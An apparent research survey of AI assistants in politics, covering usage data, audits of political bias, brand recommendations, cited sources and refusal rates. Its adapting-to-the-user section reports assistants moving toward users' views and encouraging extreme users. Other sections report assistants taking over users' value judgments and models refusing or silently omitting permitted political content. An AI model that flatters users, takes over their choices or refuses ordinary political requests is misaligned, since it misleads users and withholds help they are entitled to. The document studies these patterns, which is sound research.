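Claude's users may not be typical, but public collections of conversations with other assistants show a similar pattern. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three such collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Two language models sorted the users' messages by topic and purpose, and human coders checked 3,000 of them. Political content appeared in 3.9% of conversations. Users sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages, asked for help with writing in 13%, had a document processed in 11.8%, and expressed an opinion or argued in 9.4%.

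Political conversations covered much more than campaigns. In the largest collection, only 4.8% of them were about elections and voting, while policy and government services each accounted for nearly 19%. Political content was also more common in longer conversations. In the same collection, it appeared in 2.6% of single-question exchanges and 12.4% of those with eleven or more user messages. Longer conversations give the assistant more chances both to leave things out and to correct earlier omissions.

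None of the three collections is a random sample of users. One consists of conversations that people chose to share, and 18.7% of that collection was political. The models also labeled too many messages as political, since the human coders disagreed with that label for nearly a quarter of the messages the models flagged.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

Much of the gap between the UK survey's 32% of chatbot users and Anthropic's figure of about 1% of usage, both for the same election year, arises because the survey counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. According to OpenAI figures cited by Zu, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 26 each. Suppose 100 people each send 26 messages, and 32 of them send one message about the election. In a survey, 32% of users would report having asked about the election, but only 32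 of the 2,600 logged messages, or 1.2%, would be about it.

Definitions explain much of the remaining difference. Free Systems put politics at about 0.5% of US Claude conversations in spring 2026. Anthropic's October figure, also for US Claude conversations, was eleven times as high. Election season can't explain most of that gap, because Anthropic's figure for elections alone was only 0.51%. Free Systems counted a conversation only if its main topic was "politics and public record", while Anthropic's broader measure included following the news, policy research and dealing with government services.

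People answering surveys also forget what they asked, or give the answer that makes them sound like conscientious citizens. Some may count the AI summaries at the top of Google's results as a chatbot. Logs avoid these errors but cover only one company's product, and Claude's users often use it for business and homework. An analyst also can't tell from a conversation whether the user voted, or what else they read before deciding. Surveys are better for estimating how many people use assistants, and logs are better for finding out what kind of help they want.

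### Advice and personal decisions

People rely on assistants more heavily in their private lives than in politics. In the Pew survey, 20% used chatbots for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support, ABC News reports. Conlon and Schwardmann also mention money, job searches and legal matters. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's study of its users, which Zu cites, classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as getting something done and 11% as expressing.

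Most advice leaves the decision with the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations where it might not, using a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

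The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the person that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, to rank jobs above nature when they don't feel that way. Or the person might ask the assistant to write a public comment on the plan, then send it even though it doesn't express their view.

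The study has a category for each of these dangers, and two of the categories concern delegation. Value judgment distortion potential applies when a user hands moral judgments to the assistant. In some conversations, Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to them. Action distortion potential applies when a user hands over an action or decision that depends on their values. Some people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

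The most common severe category, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so severe delegation of either kind was rarer still. Rates were considerably higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers measured only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or did next. They did find some users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

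These rates don't measure how many people follow an assistant's advice. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as a problem in itself, so they would not normally count someone who asks an assistant which dishwasher to buy and then buys the one it recommends. This ordinary reliance is probably worth more than the extreme cases to a provider with something to sell.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so they may not object when an assistant takes over too much. A provider that trains its model to win approval could therefore encourage delegation without intending to. These conversations also seemed to make up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who was leaving ratings.

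### An attention share for the largest assistant

These figures give a rough upper limit on ChatGPT's attention share, the average fraction of people's news sources that it represents. Suppose the 1% of people who call AI their main source of news give it half their attention, and the other 9% who use it weekly treat it as one of five equal sources. All assistants together then have an attention share of 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.023, or 2.3%.

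ChatGPT's part of that might be 45%. User shares for the four products in the Pew survey add up to 99 percentage points, including 44 for ChatGPT, and Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 45.3% of the market for chatbot apps. Its attention share would then be about 1%, and by Prat's formula, its provider could at worst overturn a lead of about one percentage point. This estimate combines international data on news with market data that may not fit every country, but a more exact figure would change the result little.

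If a quarter of people got their news mainly from chatbots, the result would depend on how many other sources they kept and whether they all used the same assistant. The table assumes that the other three quarters don't use assistants for news.

| Situation | All assistants | Largest assistant | Lead it could overturn at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as in 2026 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1 point |
| A quarter of people give assistants half their attention, and the largest gets 45% of it | 12.5% | 5.6% | 6 points |
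| The same quarter all use one assistant | 12.5% | 12.5% | 14 points |
| The same quarter all use one assistant and have no other source | 25% | 25% | 33 points |

An assistant with a 12.5% attention share would have about the same share as the leading news organisation has, on average, in the countries that Kennedy and Prat studied. The leads in the last column assume that every user is naive. If only one in ten users were naive, the 6-point lead in the second row would shrink to about 0.6 points, and the 33-point lead in the last row to under 3.

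The estimate leaves out the summaries that Google puts above its search results, because the Reuters Institute asked about standalone chatbots. People see these summaries without deciding to consult an assistant. If the estimate included them, Google might have a larger share than OpenAI.

A national average is also a poor guide to an obscure contest. Suppose 10% of voters learned about a judicial race or a school bond only from an assistant, and the largest assistant answered 45% of them. Its attention share for that contest would be 4.5%, enough at worst to overturn a lead of nearly 5 points. Nobody has published figures on how many voters rely only on an assistant for such contests, although Anthropic's Election Day data suggest that people most want to be told how to vote in them.

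## Audits of answers: which issues, parties, products and sources assistants favour

A large audience gives a provider little influence if its assistant's answers match what people would have read anyway. Researchers use audits to look for differences, putting planned questions to a deployed assistant and measuring patterns in its answers. They have found, for example, that certain parties almost never appear in voting advice, and that one man's website appeared in three quarters of Copilot's answers about the 2026 US midterms. But few of these patterns look like something a provider would have chosen.

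### How an audit works

Auditors write a set of questions and send them to the assistant, ideally many times and from new accounts with no memory of earlier conversations. They then turn the answers into numbers, for instance by counting how often each party appears. When there are thousands of answers, auditors usually have another language model do this and check a sample by hand themselves. They compare the counts with a baseline, and the choice of baseline causes a lot of the disagreement between audits. Suppose 40% of an assistant's party mentions go to a party that has 40% of the vote and gets half of all newspaper coverage. That share is about right if mentions should match votes, too low if they should match newspaper coverage, and far too high if five parties deserve equal attention.

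The wording of a question can produce a lean by itself. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined essays, speeches and social media posts that six models wrote about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. When the request was neutral, no model wrote mostly opposing text about any proposal. However, the paper's example of a neutral request is to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. On a scale from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely for), five of the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. People who want one of these rarely want the other, so the models were probably following the wording more than any view about gender.

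Models also change, sometimes under the same name. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the date of each request because a label such as "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to a different model a month later. Results can also depend on how auditors access a model. Many use the developer interface, which may lack the public app's system prompt or web search. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* that refusal rates varied by country and by whether they used that interface.

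Researchers often study how assistants treat different people by having a second language model play the user. A model playing a conservative can hold hundreds of conversations, but it may not argue or give way as a real conservative would.

### Issues and parties

The audit closest to McCombs and Shaw's original question is by Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. It compared the issues, candidates and parties that chatbots emphasised during Norway's 2025 election campaign with those in search results and on news sites. When asked ordinary questions, chatbots emphasised very similar issues and candidates to the other two sources, presumably because they draw on the same reporting.

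The one clear difference Geiß found was that the chatbots gave all the major parties about equal attention, while the news concentrated on the largest. Equal attention benefits the smaller parties, even though it sounds neutral, and a provider could defend either policy as fair.

When the questions included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties, depending on the question. For example, a nurse who mentions her job might read mostly about hospitals without having asked about them.

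Damião and colleagues audited search engines and assistants in the week before each of the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Their questions named no party or politician. In the five European countries they studied, Google's results mentioned radical-right parties and politicians far more than any baseline would predict, by 30 percentage points compared with the polls and 17 compared with news coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would suggest, but no more than the news media did. Both ChatGPT and Copilot gave the Greens more attention than most of the baselines.

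In the US, 83% of the issues in Google's results matter more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was still 62%. Whether ChatGPT favoured Republican issues depends on the comparison. It mentioned issues that matter mostly to Republicans almost twice as often as issues that matter mostly to Democrats, but its overall emphasis was fairly close to what voters said they cared about.

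This audit has limited evidence on assistants. The paper gives the number of assistant answers as 205 in one place and 174 in another, compared with more than 4,000 pages of search results. The researchers also did not record whether mentions were friendly or hostile. The comparison is still useful because many people who consult an assistant would otherwise have used a search engine, and the search engines in this audit were more skewed.

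Assistants did much worse when researchers asked them for voting advice. The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match a user's answers to the parties' positions, and found that the same two parties kept coming first in the chatbots' advice. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that 30% of the recommendations went to the far-right PVV and 25% to the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. The regulator's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), adds that some parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never came first, even when the user's views exactly matched theirs.

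Popularity can't explain why the chatbots favoured the far-right PVV and the green left over the CDA, which was one of the PVV's closest rivals in the polls at the time, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). A political motive also seems unlikely, since hardly any company would want to promote both the far right and the green left. The chatbots seem to have reduced Dutch politics to one well-known party on the left and one on the right.

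Local parties may fare even worse. The company blog Beeble reports that the regulator repeated the exercise with five models before the 2026 municipal elections, and that fewer than 1% of the recommendations mentioned a specific local party. Purely local parties often win a large part of the vote in municipal elections.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, offer a partial explanation. They gave three recent models a short passage stating a party's position and asked what the position was, so the test did not involve web search. For German parties, the models scored about 97% on a combined measure of accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence. The score fell to 85% when the passage was vague and to 80% when a second passage contradicted it. The errors also varied with the party's name, which suggests that models fill gaps in the evidence with what they already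 associate with a party. If so, assistants should do worst on small and local parties, because clear material about them is scarce.

### Political lean

The Swedish audit measured whose side the models' texts took, not whom they mentioned. ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's texts took a side more often, and on 50 proposals most of them argued only in favour. Bruinsma and colleagues also compared each model's scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

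The measure also favours moderate parties. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, which would place it nearest to the party with the mildest positions. Being close to the Social Democrats may therefore be weak evidence that a model is left-wing.

Grok's differences from the other models are harder to dismiss. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive of deporting people for minor offences and of life sentences for teenagers. And on the two gender proposals, where the other models supported both sides, Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the existing law. Wording alone would not produce that pattern. (A Gemini model classified all of these texts, and the planned check by human coders was still unfinished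 when the paper appeared.)

A model's apparent lean also depends on the country, because the same output can look left-wing in one and centrist in another if their parties hold different positions. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Röttger and others, who used a similar method in the US and found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues used a candidate-matching quiz from Denmark's 2022 general election and placed the most popular chatbots in the centre or to the left of it.

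In March 2026 the Financial Times published a widely shared analysis by John Burn-Murdoch. Its opening, reproduced by Language Log, contrasts media that amplify radical voices, such as TikTok and the printing press, with radio and television, which favoured elites and experts. Burn-Murdoch thought chatbots probably belonged with the second group. He found that all the assistants he tested drew people away from the extremes, with Grok pulling them towards the centre-right and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

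James Rosen-Birch describes and attacks Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users and gave half of them opinions taken from survey data. These simulated users discussed political subjects with each assistant. He estimated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the assistant's response (20%).

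The weighting makes some convergence almost inevitable. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, and an assistant always answers at −1. A user at +8 moves to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2, and a user at −8 moves to −6.6. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 16 points to 12.8, and would do so whatever the assistant's position, as long as it gave both users the same answer. So the test can show assistants' positions and how much their answers vary between users, but the size of the effect on people is an assumption.

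Rosen-Birch argues that the assumption is poor. The 20% weight supposedly rests on an experiment published in *Science*, but that experiment used models instructed to persuade, and it did not find a general 20% shift. He also doubts that simulated users change their minds as people do, and argues that assistants tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Brady and Finkel make a similar point in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They accept that studies show chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but note that those chatbots were set up to challenge users with evidence. They expect companies that earn money from advertising to build assistants that flatter people instead.

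Despite these problems, the finding that Grok is to the right of its competitors looks fairly reliable, because the analysis and the Swedish audit both reached it using quite different methods. The claim that assistants will moderate public opinion is much less certain.

### Adapting to the user

Some direct evidence supports the objection that assistants agree with their users. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology outright, so the assistants had to infer it.

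The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of the conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics. The effect appeared early in a conversation and was strongest with users who held extreme views, whom the assistants sometimes encouraged to act on those views.

This and the Financial Times analysis could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If an assistant that would normally answer at −1 shifts to +3 to please the user at +8, it has moved four points towards the user, but its answer is still five points more moderate than the user's opinion. Simulated users are a poor guide to whether such a conversation would make real people more moderate or more confident in what they already thought.

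A company that wanted to move the whole public in one direction would need an assistant that resists users' views, not one that panders to them. If assistants lean whichever way the user does, their tilts to the left and right would partly cancel out in a vote count, unlike the shared error in Prat's model.

The provider also decides, mainly in post-training, how far its assistant adapts to each user. This choice also influences users, though it affects how firmly they hold their opinions more than which opinions they hold. Adaptation also limits what we can learn from the other audits, since neutral questions from a fresh account show only how the assistant answers someone it knows nothing about.

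### Products

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) introduced ChoiceEval, a method for testing whether assistants' recommendations favour particular brands or cultures. They defined nine kinds of consumer, such as budget-conscious or wellness-focused, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each kind on each of ten topics, making 207 questions per topic and 2,070 in all. In March 2025 they put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a new session, then extracted the first five recommendations from each answer.

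Each model recommended five brands, places or institutions per answer. The one it recommended most often for a topic appeared in 70–76% of answers on average, whatever the consumer wanted. The table shows each model's most frequent recommendation for five of the topics and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 89% |
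| Smartphones | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 100% |
| Laptops | Lenovo, 70% | Dell, 85% | Dell, 82% |
| Running shoes | Brooks, 70% | Nike, 86% | Nike, 73% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 43% |

Some of these figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. There are so few big smartphone makers, for example, that one would expect any list of five to include Samsung. The tilt towards American companies is more interesting. Rienecker and colleagues measured it with the logarithm of the ratio of American recommendations to those from another region, so 0 means equal numbers. For hotel chains, GPT-4o averaged 2.41 against Asia, which means American chains appeared roughly 11 times as often as Asian ones (*e*^2.41 ≈ 11). For electric cars the ratio was about 2.4 to 1, although the Chinese company BYD sells more of them than any other company.

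Part of this tilt may come from asking in English. Gemini's top weekend destination was Asheville, North Carolina, an odd suggestion for the researchers, who were in Sweden, but one that might have suited an American. Nothing in the wording of the question indicated where they were. But the questions about hotels and cars had no obvious American slant.

The most likely cause of the pattern is that all three models learned from text in which American brands are prominent. The providers' commercial interests don't explain it well. DeepSeek is Chinese but recommended Tesla in nine answers out of ten, and Google sells Pixel phones but Gemini recommended Samsung most often. Whatever the cause, a hotel chain that the assistants never recommend loses bookings.

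This audit may be most useful as a record of answers from before advertising. According to Brady and Finkel, ads reached ChatGPT's free users in February 2026, and OpenAI promised that they would not influence its answers. Anyone can repeat the 2,070 questions and see whether advertisers have moved up the lists. The comparison would be imperfect because the models have also changed, but those changes would be unlikely to explain a jump confined to advertisers.

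### Sources: the Ballot Brief

People outside the company have some of the power over an assistant's answers. The best example so far is the Ballot Brief, the one-person website behind the Washington Post investigation that Chua discusses. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates, and he had chatbots in mind as readers from the start.

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports how often AI assistants cited Ezrick's website, the Ballot Brief. The Post and the data firm Promptwatch asked assistants from six companies to make a voter guide for an address in each of the roughly 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. By Ezrick's own count, Microsoft's AI systems referred to it more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

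A database of candidates is unusually well suited to this test's request for every race on the ballot and the candidates' views. Other election questions might have produced fewer citations. A citation also doesn't show how much of an answer came from the site.

Website owners have long tried to rise in search results, and they are now learning what gets chatbots to cite them. Jacob Loukota runs Smarter.Vote, another small election site made with AI, which he says bots have cited 1.7 million times. He didn't plan this, but he thinks bots cite the site because it lists its sources. These newcomers may also have been lucky, because Ballotpedia, an established election site with a team of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT through faulty security settings.

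Errors on such sites reach voters through AI assistants. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that Copilot repeated a mistake from The Ballot Brief, which had credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office. ChatGPT repeated an error from a small Georgia website that had put a county in the wrong congressional district. The website's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him.

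Across more than 3,000 guides, the assistants failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so about 11% of all the guides had the wrong House race. Many guides included a warning, often at the bottom, that they might contain mistakes.

Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about bias as well as mistakes, because Ezrick was recently an executive at Rumble, a video platform popular with the American right. None of the errors the Post described obviously favours one party. But someone could quietly slant a database of candidates, for instance by writing longer and warmer profiles for one party. Werdmuller expects well-funded interests to compete for this kind of influence.

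After the Post contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief dropped to only 4% of its answers, and the site lost most of its reach there. Claude began citing the site more often, after relying on non-profit voter guides in the first round of tests.

### Intent and effects on users

The Dutch regulator stressed that the chatbots it tested were not deliberately biased, and attributed their failings to how such systems work. That is probably right, but an audit can't prove it. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) describes how assistants combine web search, biases from training and later filtering in a single process. An auditor sees only the final answer, and Camargo's proof shows that different causes can produce identical answers.

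The pattern of a tilt can still be evidence of whether it serves the provider's interests. A tilt towards two opposing parties, or towards a competitor's phones, probably does not serve those interests. The main exception among these audits is Grok, whose conservative positions on migration and gender resemble opinions that its owner, Elon Musk, has expressed publicly. Those positions could come from an instruction, the choice of training text or the people who rated Grok's answers. Finding out which would require internal documents, published prompts or testimony from staff.

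Audits also don't measure whether people read the answers or are influenced by them. Geiß therefore added a small survey of Norwegian voters to his study. He concluded that chatbots had little impact on the 2025 campaign, because few people used them and those who did mostly asked the kind of question that chatbots answer with the same agenda as the news.

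## Audits of refusals: what assistants decline to discuss

In March 2026, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times for a protest flyer against Donald Trump and five times for one against Xi Jinping. It wrote all five flyers against Trump and none against Xi. The test was part of *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

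### Four kinds of refusal

Some refusals are explicit. When the Oversight Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the King of Thailand, the model replied that it could not criticise him or violate the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime.

Other assistants deflect questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Russian model YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden with a statement that many websites had information on the topic and a link to a search page.

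An assistant can also give a stock official line instead of doing what the user asked. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek to repeat a Wikipedia text about Taiwan. It instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China."

The last kind is silent omission. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship. The model described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites.

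Omission is the hardest kind of refusal to notice because users must already know what is missing. After an open refusal, they at least know there is something to look up elsewhere. Pan and Xu argue that well-informed people often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, so the people who lose most are those who wanted to learn the basics.

To detect omissions, Noels and colleagues used agreement between models as their baseline. If at least 80% of the models mentioned, for example, that a politician had committed a war crime, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. By this measure, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left things out, so an audit of open refusals alone would have made it look quite frank. The measure is rough because Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than most, the panel was mainly Western,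 and the models agreed on an accusation for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

### What causes them

The easiest cause of a refusal to identify is a filter, which is separate software that checks the question or the finished answer and can block either. Noels and colleagues infer a filter when the developer interface returns an error or when the same sentence appears in reply to many different questions. They attribute refusals with varied wording to post-training, and these refusals may appear in one conversation but not the next.

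DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which lets auditors see some of what an answer omits. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that had led the authorities to censor news articles. Twelve questions produced an error or a blank. For another 72, or about 11%, the reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage. A keyword count could misclassify a paraphrase as a change of subject, but the example answer printed in the paper is plainly unrelated to the question.

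Researchers disagree about how much of DeepSeek's behaviour comes from the model itself. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that a copy on Amazon's servers showed no such difference, which suggests that DeepSeek's own service was the cause. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and others in which the refusals persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on R1's output. The Oversight Board also used copies hosted by other companies, with the hosts' extra filters switched off, and R1 still refused far more often when the target was a repressive government. Both the model and the service around it probably contribute.

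An assistant can repeat a government's official line because of its training data, even if no one at the provider intended it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched text from state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese documents, but as much as 24% of some groups of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers also trained Meta's Llama 2 on as few as 6,400 articles from state-coordinated media. When asked in Chinese, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time.

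The experiment measured tone, not refusals. Missing text could cause omissions in a similar way, since decades of censorship have removed much of what Chinese people wrote about protests. Noels and colleagues cite a study that found a sign of this in Western models, which avoided topics banned in China when the question was in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but not when it was in traditional characters. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used software that recognises sanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found evidence of such bias in every model it tested.

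An assistant that searches the web may omit something because its search service has removed the relevant pages, perhaps after a legal demand. The user would get a normal-looking answer based on the remaining pages. The main audits of refusals questioned models through developer interfaces and did not test for this.

### Chinese models and Chinese law

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

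Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more often than American ones simply because they learned from different text or had less funding. When they also asked the questions in English, each model refused somewhat less often, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between languages. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, whose answers are available on China's censored search engine, and a general lack of ability would not explain this pattern.

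Pan and Xu's evidence on false answers is weaker. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat completely wrong answers like this as a possible sign of censorship. But two of the four Chinese models gave such answers about 8% of the time, within the American models' range of 6–10%. Only DeepSeek, at 22%, clearly stands out, and some of the other models' wrong answers must be ordinary mistakes.

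The most likely reason for the refusals is Chinese law. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, as Pan and Xu quote it, requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Article 17 requires any service that could affect public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. In 2024, 238 services did so. Under Article 21, violators face penalties set by existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data security.

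These rules affect several stages of a model's development. According to the internet regulator's reports on a 2025 campaign, BaiChuan tightened its standards for collecting web text, while other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content. The prohibitions are vague, so a cautious company has reason to block too much. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

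ChatGLM refused least and was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect. That fits the legal explanation, but ChatGLM is only one model and has academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

The pattern has continued in newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, compared how often 19 models complied with prompts based on harmless claims and prompts based on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless prompts and 18% of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on the China-critical prompts, and its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of those 200 prompts. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical prompts (83%) than with the harmless ones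 (70%).

Some providers outside China also seem most cautious about politicians who matter to the public or government at home. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, most of them from 2024, to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but the two Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

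### American models and foreign leaders

The Oversight Board's study is the best evidence that American models sometimes behave as though foreign speech laws applied to everyone. Working in English from Australia, the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The table gives the refusal rates for seven of the ten.

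| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

One Google model is the third most lopsided in this table and another never refused, so a simple company-wide ban on criticising certain governments can't explain the gap.

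The models' refusals don't seem to follow local law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdogan, even though Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other places with freer speech. The models may have learned which subjects people treat as delicate, whether or not the law restricts them.

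Assistants' own explanations are little help in understanding their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to criticise Erdogan, saying it couldn't target any political figure "regardless of country," but it did criticise Trump and King Charles. A model's stated reason is itself generated text, and the Oversight Board warns that users may mistake it for an actual policy.

These refusals also do not mean that a model favours the government concerned. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write any of the five flyers against Xi, but whenever it gave a clear answer about whether to support an authority in one of the restrictive countries, the answer was no.

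The study is limited because it tested the underlying models without the instructions and filters of consumer apps, and because asking for a flyer differs from asking a question. Someone who can't get a flyer against Xi may still get a full account of his record. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on this research and the study by Waight and colleagues, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

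### Elections and contested topics in the US

American providers have given three main reasons for holding back on politics. Google said in late 2023 that it would be cautious with election topics because generative AI was new, which is partly a worry about accuracy. OpenAI emphasised harm, saying in early 2024 that it wanted to prevent uses that could undermine the democratic process. Anthropic appeals to neutrality and trains Claude to be "politically even-handed." xAI instead aims to maximise users' control, and Grok 4 Fast almost never refused the Oversight Board's requests for political opinions. When the Board asked whether to support the Japanese government, Grok answered "No," while Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that this depended on the user's values.

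The MIT-led team that questioned a dozen models almost daily in 2024 also studied refusals. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked models which candidates best fitted words such as "trustworthy" or "corrupt." GPT models refused most often, Gemini models least often, and Claude models were in between. Noels and colleagues, by contrast, found a high refusal rate for Gemini, perhaps because they had Google's default filters on and asked a different kind of question.

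Many of the models also refused to predict the winner. Cen and colleagues got around this by asking how different groups of voters would answer exit polls. Suppose a model's answers are that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters would name healthcare as their main concern. If everyone voted for one of the two, these figures are consistent only if Harris wins 60% of the vote, because 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44. The models' actual answers implied predictions despite the refusals, but the predictions were inconsistent, with a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others.

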